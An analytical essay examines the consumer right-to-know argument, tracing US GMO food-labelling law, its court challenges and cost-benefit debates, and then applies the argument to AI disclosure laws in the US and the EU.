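# The Consumer Right-to-Know Argument: From GMO Food Labels to AI Disclosure

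## How the right to know became US food-labelling law

Proponents of the consumer right-to-know argument hold that buyers are entitled to choose products on whatever grounds matter to them, including grounds that no safety regulator considers relevant. They conclude that if a seller knows how a product was made and buyers can't tell by looking, the seller owes them a label that tells them, even if the product is perfectly safe.

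The right-to-know argument calls for a process label, meaning a label about how something was made rather than what it contains or does. American campaigners developed the argument over some two decades of dispute about genetically modified food, and in 2016 Congress passed a federal labelling law. Legislators and advocates have since used similar reasoning to support duties to label AI-generated content and to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The food dispute is much older and has already produced a statute, regulations and an appeals court ruling on what the label must cover.

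GMO stands for "genetically modified organism", and GMO food is food made from organisms whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by inserting DNA that gives a crop a useful trait, such as surviving a weedkiller. US farmers have grown these crops since 1996. *New Bioengineered (aka GM) Food Disclosure Law* (Jaffe and Kuzma, 2021) reports that by 2021 they were growing modified varieties of ten crops, and that these varieties made up the vast majority of the country's corn, soybean, upland cotton, sugar beet and canola acreage. Shoppers mostly encounter these crops as oil, starch, syrup and sugar, after several stages of factory processing, and much of the later litigation centred on that processing.

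### Why the FDA refused to require labels

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most US food labels, set out its position in a policy dated 29 May 1992, before any of these crops reached the shops. The key premise, as Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains, was that regulators protect safety best by looking at a food's characteristics rather than how it was produced. The agency would presume that GMO foods were "generally recognized as safe", a legal category that exempts an ingredient from the approval process for food additives. Companies did not have to submit their products for review before selling them.

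The refusal to require labels followed from the same premise. US food law treats a label as misleading if it leaves out a material fact, and in its *Statement of Policy* (1992) the FDA took "material" to refer to differences in the food itself, such as its composition, nutritional value or potential to cause allergies. The agency's example was a tomato carrying a peanut protein, which would need a label unless the developer could show that the protein would not set off allergic reactions. It would need the label because of the protein, however the protein got there, so a modified tomato with no such difference needed no label.

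The FDA read one word of a statute in a way that made shoppers' interest in knowing legally irrelevant. It never found that shoppers had no such interest. Supporters of a right to know reject the FDA's reading.

Campaigners had little scientific support on safety. In May 2016, about ten weeks before the federal law, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). *GMO foods pose greater risk to agriculture than human health, experts say* (Bonessi, 2016) reports that the committee reviewed almost 900 studies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the genetically engineered crops then on sale differed from conventionally bred ones in their risks to human health. It acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect, but National Geographic noted that it applied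 this caveat to any new food, engineered or not, which makes the caveat less useful to campaigners. The committee also concluded that protecting public health did not justify mandatory labels, but added that labelling involved value choices that a technical assessment could not settle.

### The state campaigns

With the federal route closed, campaigners went to the states. In November 2012 Californians rejected Proposition 37, formally the "California Right to Know Genetically Engineered Food Act", by roughly 51 per cent to 49. It would have required labels on most genetically engineered food sold in shops.

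Connecticut and Maine then passed labelling laws, but each made its law conditional on neighbouring states doing the same, so neither took effect immediately. Vermont attached no such condition, as Keller and Heckman's *Vermont Legislature Passes GMO Labeling Bill* noted at the time. Its bill passed 28 to 2 in the Senate and 114 to 30 in the House, according to Vermont Law School. On 8 May 2014, the governor signed the Vermont Legislature's *An Act Relating To The Labeling Of Food Produced With Genetic Engineering* (2014), usually called Act 120, which was to apply from 1 July 2016.

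The legislators wrote several kinds of reasons into the act. Several of the formal findings concern safety testing, including that federal law required no independent testing of these foods and that nobody in the United States had carried out long-term or epidemiological studies of people eating them. The act then sets out four purposes: to let people avoid potential health risks if they choose, to inform shoppers who worry about the environmental effects of growing the crops, to prevent confusion and deception, and to give people the facts they need to make food choices for religious reasons.

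The religious purpose of Vermont's law comes closest to a pure right-to-know claim. Some believers object to tampering with the genetic makeup of living things, and no toxicology result could answer that objection because it isn't about toxicity. The health purpose, by contrast, depends on a doubt about safety that better evidence could weaken or remove. The law therefore rested partly on the right-to-know argument and partly on an older kind of argument about precaution.

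Food companies that sold nationally might now need a different label for every state, so a single federal standard became attractive even to firms that had spent years opposing any labels.

### What Congress required

Congress passed the bill on 14 July 2016 and President Obama signed it on 29 July. By then, Vermont's requirement had been in force for four weeks, long enough for researchers to study its effect on shoppers' attitudes.

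Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) introduced the term "bioengineered" for food that "contains genetic material that has been modified" by recombinant DNA techniques in the laboratory, if conventional breeding could not have produced the modification and it does not occur in nature. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of GMO food. It is also odd for a process label, because it depends on what is in the food as well as on how the crop was modified.

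Manufacturers may disclose bioengineered food through text on the package, a symbol, or an electronic link such as a QR code. The words beside the link may be only "Scan here for more food information" or an updated equivalent, so a shopper who does not scan it learns nothing about bioengineering. Restaurants and very small manufacturers are exempt. Meat, milk and eggs do not count as bioengineered merely because the animal ate modified feed. Modified sweet corn in a canned stew needs no disclosure if pork is the main ingredient, because pork falls under a separate meat-inspection law. But a soup that lists broth, then carrots, then chicken does come under the rules.

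In exchange for a national duty to disclose, the states lost their power to go further. No state may keep a labelling requirement for covered foods unless it is identical to the federal one. A second provision uses the broader term "genetic engineering" and bars state labelling rules for food and seed. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which Congress put in charge of the details, interprets this ban as covering more than the duty to disclose does. If that is right, a food made with some newer technique could fall outside the federal definition, and no state could require a label.

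Under the safety clause, regulators may not treat a bioengineered food that has passed federal pre-market review as safer or less safe than its conventional counterpart solely because it is bioengineered. The clause's wording remained unchanged in the U.S. Code (2024).

This makes the law a clear example of a label detached from safety. Most mandatory statements on food packages, such as allergen declarations, exist because the information bears on someone's health. Congress required the bioengineered disclosure but ruled out that reason in the same section, so any justification for the label has to rest on something other than danger. Congress also denied USDA any power to recall a food over a missing bioengineered label, whereas an undeclared allergen is a routine ground for recall.

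The safety clause is narrower than people sometimes assume. It covers only foods that have completed federal pre-market review, which the FDA's 1992 policy did not make compulsory. The movement behind the law also relied on more than a right to know. The Center for Food Safety, the advocacy group that led the later court case, constantly invokes that right, but its *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) explains that consumers want the information "for a variety of health and environmental reasons", chiefly the pesticides used on modified crops. Congress enacted the label the campaigners had asked for but left out these claims about harm, which were a good part of their case.

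### The sugar beet problem

USDA took two more years to write the detailed rules. It asked the public 30 questions and received more than 112,000 responses, then published a draft and received about 14,000 comments. The final version, USDA's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), became fully mandatory on 1 January 2022. The department repeated in it that the disclosure conveys no information about the health, safety or environmental attributes of the food.

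The hard question was whether refined ingredients should count as bioengineered. Most American sugar beets, for example, are genetically modified, but refining removes the beet's DNA and nearly everything else except sucrose, which is the same molecule that a conventional beet yields.

Under the right-to-know argument, sugar from modified beets should clearly be labelled, because shoppers wanted to know how their food was produced. USDA considered this view, which it called Position 2, but adopted a version of Position 1 instead. It reasoned that Congress had written "contains", and that a food does not contain modified genetic material if nobody can detect any. A company could establish this by testing, or by keeping records to show that it used a refining process already validated as removing detectable material. The beets themselves might therefore need a label, but the refined sugar made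 from them would not, an example that the FDA Law Blog's *AMS Issues Final Rule BE Labeling* picked out at once. The same applied to many cooking oils.

The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, estimates that the exclusion affected about 70 per cent of all GMO food ingredients, but Neeley (2026) repeats this figure as fact in *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028*.

### Natural Grocers v. Rollins

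In July 2020, retailers and advocacy organisations, including the grocery chain Natural Grocers and the Center for Food Safety, sued USDA. Two sugar beet associations and the American Farm Bureau Federation joined the case on the government's side. A federal district court in California rejected most of the challenge in 2022. The plaintiffs appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which ruled on 31 October 2025.

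The plaintiffs won the main point on refined foods. Judge Daniel Collins (2025) wrote for the three-judge panel in *Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins* that USDA had misread the statute by equating presence with detectability, since a substance can be present in amounts too small for a given test to detect. USDA's own rule illustrated the problem, because a company that had validated its refining process could keep relying on that result even if scientists later developed a test sensitive enough to find modified DNA in the product.

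The plaintiffs also wanted the court to declare that USDA must require labels on all highly refined foods made from bioengineered ingredients, but Collins refused. The statute directs the department to determine the "amounts" of a bioengineered substance that make a food bioengineered. USDA could use that power to set a threshold at some limit of detection, and foods below it would again need no label. The judges could not uphold the existing exclusion on this ground because the department had never relied on it when writing the rule, but USDA remains free to rely on it in a future rule.

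Campaigners won, but the result is narrower than the victory they describe for the public's right to know how food is produced. The court's test is still whether modified material is physically in the food. Beet sugar that truly contained none would not be bioengineered under the court's reading, even if it came from modified beets. Under the right-to-know argument, it should still be labelled, but neither Congress nor the court has gone that far.

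The plaintiffs argued that shoppers know the terms "GMO" and "genetically engineered" and find "bioengineered" confusing. The panel rejected this argument, holding that USDA had acted reasonably in insisting on the term Congress chose, since the more familiar words might cover more techniques than the statute does.

The challengers did better on QR codes. Congress had ordered a study of whether shoppers could use digital links, and USDA concluded from it that shoppers would not have sufficient access to the information under ordinary shopping conditions. The department kept the QR option anyway and added a separate text-message option. In 2022 the district court found both options unlawful but left them in force while USDA reconsidered. The Ninth Circuit told the district court to strike them down, with enough notice for companies to change their packaging.

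On 3 August 2026, the district court issued a remedy order that voids the exclusion for undetectable material, the QR code option and the text-message option, all from 1 January 2028. The judge rejected USDA's request for a 2029 date. Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026) explains that the three provisions lapse on 1 January 2028 whether or not replacements are ready, though news reports tend to describe the date as USDA's deadline for writing new rules.

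USDA planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food in the summer of 2026 and new rules on digital disclosure in the spring of 2027, according to *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* (Begley and Schultz, 2026). By 26 August, USDA had not sent a proposal to the White House budget office for review. If no new rule is in place by 2028, the statutory definition alone will apply to refined foods, with no detection threshold. A sugar company that uses genetically modified beets would then have to decide whether its product contains traces of DNA that its tests cannot detect.

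## Whether consumers are owed the information

Congress gave campaigners a label in 2016, but it did not settle whether sellers had owed buyers that label all along. The case that they had runs roughly like this:

1. Many people care how their food is made.
2. They cannot find out by inspecting it.
3. Respect for their autonomy, or for the will of the majority, requires that they can act on that concern.
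4. Sellers will not reliably tell them.
5. So the state must make disclosure mandatory, whatever regulators have found about safety.

Most of the philosophical dispute concerns autonomy and majority will. For GMO food, though, the claim about sellers is probably the easiest to attack.

### What people care about

Jaffe and Kuzma report that American consumers generally want labels on GMO food, rank them above other kinds of label, and will pay more for food labelled non-GM. How much they care is harder to tell. In 2013, William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked Americans what they would like to see added to food labels, and only 7 per cent mentioned genetic modification. But 73 per cent said yes when asked directly whether GMO food should carry a label. Both answers may well be sincere, since most people with an opinion on labelling seem not to think about it unprompted.

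Concern about production methods is much older than GMOs. In *Preferences for Processes* (2004), the law professor Kysar points to the "Union Label" goods that American shoppers sought out, and to later worries about animal suffering, working conditions and pollution. The way a product is made need not leave a trace in it. Regulators have often dismissed such concerns for that reason, as the FDA did in 1992 when it looked only at the finished food. Kysar calls this distinction between process and product "far too thin and formalistic". He also expects consumers' purchases to matter more as markets become global and regulation lags behind. People can decline to buy a foreign factory's products even though they have no vote over how it operates.

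This is a good argument for taking the preferences seriously. It doesn't tell us which of them deserve a compulsory label.

*Labeling GM Foods*, a 2016 essay by Leone, a Harvard law student, lists many reasons why someone might reasonably want to know whether food is genetically modified. Farmers grow many modified crops because the crops survive glyphosate, a weedkiller, and American use of glyphosate rose from under 25 million pounds in 1992 to over 250 million in 2013. A modified salmon that the FDA had recently approved carries DNA from the ocean pout, an eel-like fish that isn't kosher. Other people object to modified crops concentrating farmland in a few hands, or dislike how the companies involved behave.

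The salmon is a good example for the right-to-know argument, for the same reason that the religious purpose in Vermont's law was. Glyphosate is a poor example because some modified crops, such as virus-resistant papaya, are not engineered to tolerate weedkillers, and farmers also spray glyphosate on conventional fields. A label about glyphosate would be more useful to a shopper who wanted to avoid it.

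In *On Mandatory Labeling, with Special Reference to Genetically Modified Foods* (2017), Cass Sunstein, another Harvard law professor, argues that many of the people who would pay for the label would do so because they wrongly believe GMO food is bad for their health. He says mistaken beliefs are not a sufficient reason for a mandate. That seems right about those shoppers, but it doesn't affect the kosher shopper's claim. It reduces the number of people with a good reason to want the label, which matters a great deal if we are adding up benefits but much less if each person has a right to the information.

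Almost nobody disputes that shoppers can't tell for themselves whether food is genetically modified. Economists call such food a "credence good" because the buyer can't tell even after eating it. Critics of the right-to-know argument draw a different conclusion from this than its supporters do.

### Autonomy and majority will

Sunstein and the Washington Post's editorial board had objected that shoppers would take a compulsory label as a sign that officials saw something wrong with the food. Leone's main argument is that this objection is paternalistic, since it would keep true information from adults because they might draw the wrong conclusion. Philosophers generally accept such paternalism only in exceptional cases, such as a doctor withholding news that would seriously harm a patient, and some reject it even there. Leone suggests that officials who fear a misunderstanding can add a disclaimer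 saying that the FDA sees no significant difference in safety.

Leone also points out that the law already requires many labels that imply no danger. Juice companies must say when orange juice comes from concentrate. Importers must name the country their olive oil came from. Food companies must even disclose irradiation, which the FDA believes can make food safer.

These examples show that labels can be required for reasons other than danger, but they are weaker evidence that buyers have a right to them. Juice from concentrate may taste different, so that label describes the product as well as the process. Country-of-origin labels are a closer match, but domestic producers have commercial reasons for wanting them, and a law can exist because producers lobbied for it.

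The paternalism argument has a larger gap. It works against officials who refuse to require a label because the public would misread it, but officials might also refuse because forcing someone to speak needs a justification. A government that declines to require a label lets sellers stay silent without hiding anything itself, and the buyer's autonomy has to outweigh the seller's freedom not to speak. Leone addresses this only in a footnote, which cites the Supreme Court's view that a seller's interest in withholding factual information is "minimal".

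Jonathan Adler, also a law professor, doubts that the buyer's interest in disclosure carries much weight. In a 2016 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he compares a diabetic who unknowingly eats sugar with an ethical vegetarian who unknowingly eats an animal product. The diabetic may fall ill even if she never finds out, but Adler argues that the vegetarian suffers only on learning the truth, so disclosure causes the harm it is supposed to prevent. He thinks the vegetarian's concern, though not silly, is the wrong kind to justify forcing a company to speak.

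I suspect most readers will resist this, and with some reason. A host who secretly serves meat to a vegetarian guest wrongs the guest, even if the guest never finds out. But the host knew about the guest's diet and betrayed the guest's trust. A sugar company that says nothing about its beets hasn't obviously done the same to a stranger in a supermarket. Defenders of a right to know need to show that the company has, or that strangers owe each other more candour than Adler supposes.

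Adler's other main objection is that the right would have no limits. Shoppers buying a chicken breast, to use his example, might want to know whether it was frozen or injected with saline, how the farmer treated the birds and the workers, whether the packaging is recyclable, and which politicians the company's executives support. He argues that if consumer interest is enough to justify a label, it justifies every label a legislature might require, since a legislature would be unlikely to require one that interested nobody. Each compulsory statement also takes space and attention from others that shoppers may value more.

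In January 2015, Oklahoma State University's Food Demand Survey, then run by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, found that about 82 per cent of Americans supported mandatory labels on GMO food and about 80 per cent supported them on food containing DNA. A study by Brandon McFadden and Lusk, published in 2016, found 84 per cent support for GMO labels and 80 per cent for DNA labels. Almost all food contains DNA, so a DNA label would appear on nearly everything and do little to help people choose.

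If 80 per cent support in a survey creates a duty to disclose, sellers must also label food that contains DNA, because that many people supported such labels. A defender can fairly answer that a GMO label separates some products from others, while a DNA label doesn't. But then majority support isn't enough. The label must also help people act on a concern that makes sense, and a poll can't establish that it does.

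The survey result on labelling food that contains DNA may overstate people's confusion, since some respondents probably assumed that researchers would only ask about DNA if something were wrong with it. They may have assumed the same about GMOs, which could have inflated support for GMO labels too. When Californians voted on an actual labelling law in 2012, they narrowly rejected it.

Majority will is a poor basis for a right because a majority that votes for a label can later vote to remove it. The people with the clearest reasons unrelated to safety for wanting the information, such as religious believers with unusual dietary rules, are also often a small minority. Any claim they have on the seller must rest on autonomy.

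### Whether sellers would tell people anyway

Even if shoppers have a claim to be able to act on their concern, they may not need a mandatory label if companies already supply what they need. In *The Cost of Mandatory GMO Labeling*, a blog post written during California's 2012 campaign, Lusk argued that people who want to avoid GMO food can already buy certified organic or certified non-GMO products, and that firms can profit by providing the information if consumers value it.

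Adler argues that when one company advertises an attractive feature, shoppers start to wonder about the companies that haven't mentioned it, and those competitors come under pressure to match the claim if they can. He cites kosher certification, which many large food companies pay for even though observant Jews are a small part of the market. He concedes that firms with a poor record on labour or human rights may keep quiet about it, but expects competitors with better records to advertise them.

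There are two decent replies. First, the voluntary market is confusing for many consumers who want to avoid GMO products, according to Jaffe and Kuzma. Second, non-GMO food costs more, so people with less money may be unable to afford it.

A mandatory label does little to lower the price of non-GMO food. Lusk says these products cost more because they are more expensive to produce, and USDA gives the details in its 2018 rule. Farmers have to find unmodified seed, keep the crop separate during planting, harvest and transport, and sometimes drive past the nearest grain elevator to one that will handle it separately. They would still have to do all of this if GMO products carried a label. A shopper who can't afford the premium would learn for certain that she is buying GMO food, but she could already have guessed that about most unlabelled American products made with corn or soy.

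The confusion is a better reason for government action, but clearer rules for voluntary claims might deal with it. The 2016 law did a little of this by treating organic certification as enough to claim that a food isn't bioengineered.

I think the weakest step in the argument, as applied to GMO food, is the claim that sellers will not reliably tell people what they are buying. Sellers of GMO food mostly stayed silent, but sellers of non-GMO food told shoppers about theirs, and a shopper who wants to avoid GMOs mainly needs to find the alternative. A defender can still say it's unfair that people who object have to do the searching, but that is a more modest complaint than saying they are denied the information.

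### What the label would have to be worth

Sunstein himself judges a label by whether its benefits justify its costs. He finds that US agencies have handled the benefits in four ways. Some say that nobody can quantify them. Some predict particular outcomes, such as better health or lower bills. Some estimate what people would pay for the information. Others use break-even analysis, calculating how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs and then judging whether benefits of that size are plausible. Sunstein thinks willingness to pay is the best measure in principle, but that break-even analysis is sometimes the most we can expect in practice.

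USDA published the cost figures we need for a break-even calculation. CEIC's *United States Number of Households*, which uses Census Bureau data, gives 127.586 million households for 2018. Dividing one by the other produces the following:

| USDA's 2018 cost estimate | Total | Per household |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $569 million to $3.9 billion | $4.46 to $30.57 |
| Each later year | $51 million to $117 million | $0.40 to $0.92 |
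| Annualised, 3% discount rate | $68 million to $234 million | $0.53 to $1.83 |
| Annualised, 7% discount rate | $91 million to $391 million | $0.71 to $3.06 |

The annualised rows spread the first-year cost over all future years, as if companies had borrowed the money and paid interest on it forever. At 3 per cent, the low first-year estimate of $569 million becomes about $17 million a year. Adding the $51 million of continuing costs gives $68 million a year.

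The label therefore breaks even if the average household values it at between 53 cents and $3.06 a year. Those amounts are small, but the average includes households that don't care about the label. If only one household in five cares, each of them has to value it at roughly $2.70 to $15.30 a year.

The estimate is also for the rule with its original exemption for refined ingredients, which a court has since voided from 2028. Costs could rise once companies have to account for ingredients such as sugar and oil. Part of the estimated cost comes from avoiding the label, since USDA assumed that the makers of 20 per cent of products would try to switch to ingredients that weren't bioengineered.

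USDA did not say whether households value the label that highly. It expected no benefit to health or the environment, and called any benefit to consumers "difficult to measure". It quantified only the saving from replacing Vermont's law with a national one, at $40 million to $49 million a year using the 3 per cent rate. That saving comes from having one labelling law instead of several, so it does not show whether anyone gains from knowing.

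Economists could measure willingness to pay, but they disagree about what it would show. Lusk has used the method himself, and in *The Benefits of Mandatory GMO Labeling* (2016) he explains why a price premium for non-GMO food isn't enough to show that a label has value. Drawing on work by the economists Foster and Just, he argues that information has economic value only if it would change what people buy. Suppose someone buys ten cartons of milk a month, learns that the milk is contaminated, and would now buy only four at the same price. The value of the information is the amount we would have to pay her to go on buying ten. If a shopper reads a GMO label and buys the same food as before, the label has produced no measurable value, even if she said in a survey that she prefers non-GMO food.

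Lusk doubts that the method works for GMO food. Contaminated milk hurts people even if they never hear about the contamination, but someone who unknowingly eats GMO food will never notice any difference, so Lusk finds it unclear whether that person has lost anything that calls for compensation. This is Adler's point about the vegetarian in economic terms, and anyone who rejected Adler's version should reject this one too.

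Mistaken beliefs are another problem, which Lusk illustrates with a puzzle that Paul Portney published in 1992. The 1,000 adults of Happyville believe that a natural substance in their water causes cancer. The world's ten best risk assessors test the substance and find no sign that it does. The residents don't believe them, and each would still pay $1,000 a year for a treatment plant. Should the town's director of environmental protection build it? Judged by willingness to pay, which totals $1 million a year, the answer is yes, although the plant would remove a substance that appears to be harmless. Lusk declines to answer, quoting his PhD adviser's remark that the question is beyond an economist's philosophical training.

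Kysar argues that what shoppers want depends partly on what they know about production, which in turn depends on the disclosure rules. Lawmakers who consult existing preferences to decide whether to require a label are therefore relying on preferences that the label's absence helped to form. With a label, people might come to care more about how products are made, or they might get used to the label and stop noticing it.

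Because of these problems, the break-even figure can't settle the matter, though it's still useful to know that the disagreement is over a few dollars per household per year. Someone who believes in a right to know won't accept that consumers have that right at 54 cents but not at 52. But a few dollars from every household adds up to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it's reasonable to ask what the public gets for it.

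### How American courts have treated the claim

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have therefore challenged labelling laws as compelled speech, and judges have had to decide whether a consumer's wish to know justifies the requirement.

The main precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose that. The government may require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. This test is much easier to satisfy than the usual one for restrictions on commercial speech,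 from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the government to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

Lawyers disagree about how far the easier test extends. Adler thinks *Zauderer* merely applied *Central Hudson* to a case where the substantial interest, preventing deception, was obvious. On his reading, a state that wants a label for another reason must first show that the reason is substantial, and a consumer's right to know can't qualify.

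The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont, came close to this view in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996). Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with rBST, a synthetic growth hormone that increases milk production. The FDA had found no significant difference between this milk and milk from untreated cows. Vermont defended its law by citing strong consumer interest and didn't claim that the law protected health. The majority held that "consumer curiosity alone is not a strong enough state interest" to compel even an accurate statement, and worried, much as Adler does, that there would be no end to the information states could require. Judge Leval, dissenting, thought that Vermonters had real concerns about human health, the cows and the survival of small dairy farms, and that the majority had belittled those concerns by calling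 them curiosity.

*Amestoy* is the clearest judicial rejection of the right-to-know argument in its pure form, but a state can easily get around it. In 2001, the same court upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on products containing mercury and limited *Amestoy* to cases where the state has no interest beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, was more receptive to mandatory disclosure in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014). Meat companies had challenged a rule that made them state where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The full court upheld the rule, holding that *Zauderer* applies to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. The judges relied on shoppers' interest in the information, the long history of country-of-origin labels and the labels' possible usefulness during an outbreak of food poisoning. They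 did not say that shoppers' interest was sufficient by itself. Judge Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that an interest in giving consumers information can't be enough, because every disclosure rule does that.

Vermont's GMO law came before a federal district court the following year, in *Grocery Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2015). The food industry relied on *Amestoy*. Judge Christina Reiss applied the *Zauderer* test and refused to block the labelling requirement, because this time the legislature had recorded reasons other than curiosity, including health, the environment and religious practice. Legislators had apparently learned to do this from the milk case. The industry appealed, and the Second Circuit heard argument in October 2015, but Congress displaced the state law before the court ruled.

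The federal label is more vulnerable to the *Amestoy* objection than the Vermont label it replaced, because USDA has disclaimed most of the reasons that persuaded Judge Reiss.

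## How the argument is used for AI disclosure

USDA defended its label with little more than shoppers' interest in knowing. Advocates of AI disclosure can also point to fraud, fake political videos and cloned voices, and they usually mention these dangers alongside a right to know. So a senator who says that people deserve to know what AI made could be making the right-to-know argument or relying on the anti-deception rationale, that without disclosure people would believe something false and could be harmed by it.

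The right-to-know argument differs from the anti-deception rationale in that it would still require disclosure if the content were accurate and harmless and fooled nobody. Under GMO labeling rules, for example, a can of modified sweet corn needs its label even if every shopper already assumes the corn is modified and no toxicologist is worried about it. A disclosure duty that would lapse under those conditions rests on the anti-deception rationale, even if its supporters often mention rights.

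### The AI Labeling Act

Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy proposed a federal labelling rule in the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023). The rule would have required a notice on any image, video, audio or text if generative AI had materially altered the meaning a reasonable person would take from it, even if no one would mistake the content for human work.

Schatz introduced a new version on 24 June 2026 with John Curtis and Mark Warner. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) excludes text, and it covers images, video and audio only if a reasonable person would believe AI had not generated them. The 2023 bill could have required a label on a surreal clip that everyone recognises as AI-generated, but the new bill wouldn't.

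The new bill still covers some content that is accurate and harmless. If a textbook publisher illustrates a chapter with an accurate AI image of a bridge, and pupils would take it for a photograph, the image may need a label even though the pupils would be wrong only about where it came from. The chatbot clause goes further, because anyone who offers an AI chatbot must identify it as one, even to people who opened the app to talk to a machine. That duty passes the test, although the Federal Trade Commission could make exceptions.

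The sponsors' language is broader than their bill. In *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), Schatz says that "any digital content" made by AI should carry a label, so that people "aren't fooled or scammed". The press release's examples are all deceptions: fake pictures of an explosion near the Pentagon and of Donald Trump's arrest, and scam calls in a relative's voice. Curtis comes closer to a pure right to know when he says people deserve to know whether a human created what they are seeing.

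The Authors Guild endorsed the bill, arguing that readers deserve to know whether a human wrote what they are reading. But the labelling duty doesn't apply to text, so it wouldn't give readers that information. A working group would only recommend practices for text. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4915 (119th)*.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supported both versions. In its statement on the first, *Bipartisan Bill Is "Crucial Guardrail" Against Dangerous Misuses of Generative AI*, the group claims that Americans have "the right to know what is real and what is artificially produced". It also concedes that some AI content is "fun and harmless", but gives no reason to label that content. Its reasons all concern election deepfakes, fake celebrity endorsements and robocalls.

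### Bots that must say what they are

California's 2018 bot law fails every part of the test. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only if they use a bot intending to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and to promote a sale or influence a vote. A person may therefore let a bot that chats about gardening pass for human, as long as they aren't using it to promote a sale or influence a vote.

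In 2025, Assembly Member Wilson tried to replace this 2018 rule with a general duty for bots to identify themselves when they first communicated with someone and to answer truthfully if asked. Her bill dropped any need to prove intent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) records her view that Californians "have a right to know who—or what—they are interacting with online", whether in customer service, healthcare or social media. This sounds like the right-to-know argument, but the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025), as amended that April, covers only bots that "a reasonable person could believe" are human. A committee held back the bill in August 2025, and the 2018 wording was still in the code in May 2026.

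Utah's rule is closer to a true right to know. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer clearly asks. The customer doesn't have to show that the answer affects the price, the quality of the service or anyone's safety. Margaret Woolley Busse, who runs the state's Department of Commerce, says in Michigan Public's *Want to opt out of AI?* (2025) that people "just want to be able to know". Supporters of such laws add that disclosure lets people who dislike AI avoid it, which is almost exactly what campaigners said about GMO food.

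Unlike a label on everything, a duty to answer informs people who care enough to ask without showing a label to everyone else. QR codes on food packages work similarly, but typing a question to a chatbot is much easier than scanning every item in a supermarket trolley.

Utah adds a stricter duty for licensed occupations. In "high-risk" interactions, a therapist or financial adviser, for example, must disclose the use of AI before a written exchange or at the start of a spoken one, even if no one asks. These interactions include collecting health data and giving advice that someone might rely on for a major personal decision. The legislature was plainly worried about harm in these cases.

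Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, often emotional, conversations with users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to AI, and that some require repeated notices during long conversations. A user who saw the notice an hour ago learns nothing new from seeing it again. The repetition makes more sense as a harm-based label, a warning against growing too attached. A disclosure duty that applies even when nobody is fooled can therefore have little to do with a right to know.

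### The European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains the broadest set of AI disclosure duties. They are meant to help people recognise AI and so reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation", according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The exceptions to these duties mostly fit that aim.

According to TrustArc's summary of the rule, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be "obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant, and circumspect person". Businesses and others who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, but Sekwenz (2026) notes in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that content counts as a deepfake only if it would "falsely appear" authentic or truthful.

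The rule on written text requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That review gives readers less reason to worry about machine errors, but the exemption leaves readers who simply don't want machine-written news without a label to help them avoid it.

Some of the European duties don't depend on anyone being deceived. An article that no human has reviewed needs a notice even if it is accurate and nobody would mistake it for human work, so the rule on text passes the test only when no editor has reviewed the article. *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (Friedman, 2026) also lists emotion-recognition and biometric-categorisation tools among the systems that people must be told about, though that notice concerns what a system is doing to them, not how something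 was made. Companies must also mark AI output in machine-readable form, but these marks are for software to detect, so an ordinary viewer learns nothing from the marks alone.

Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across systems. Friedman points out that the vast majority of AI-assisted work needs no label. A general right to know how content was made would cover much of that work.

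### Who actually compares AI with GMO food

None of the officials and campaigners quoted above mentions GMO food. Their argument has the same structure as the food campaigns', but there is little sign that they took it from there. The comparison with GMO food is explicit in a survey about food made with AI's help.

Ingredient Communications, a public relations firm for the food industry, commissioned a survey of 1,040 British and American consumers in October 2024. Food Ingredients First's *Consumer concerns around AI use in food manufacturing pose threat to industry* reports that 83 per cent thought companies should have to declare on the label if they had used AI to design or manufacture a product, while only 4 per cent disagreed. Richard Clarke, Ingredient Communications' managing director, recalled that the media had called GMOs "Frankenstein foods" and, in his view, kept them out of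 European supermarkets. He warned food companies to explain their use of AI before the public became alarmed.

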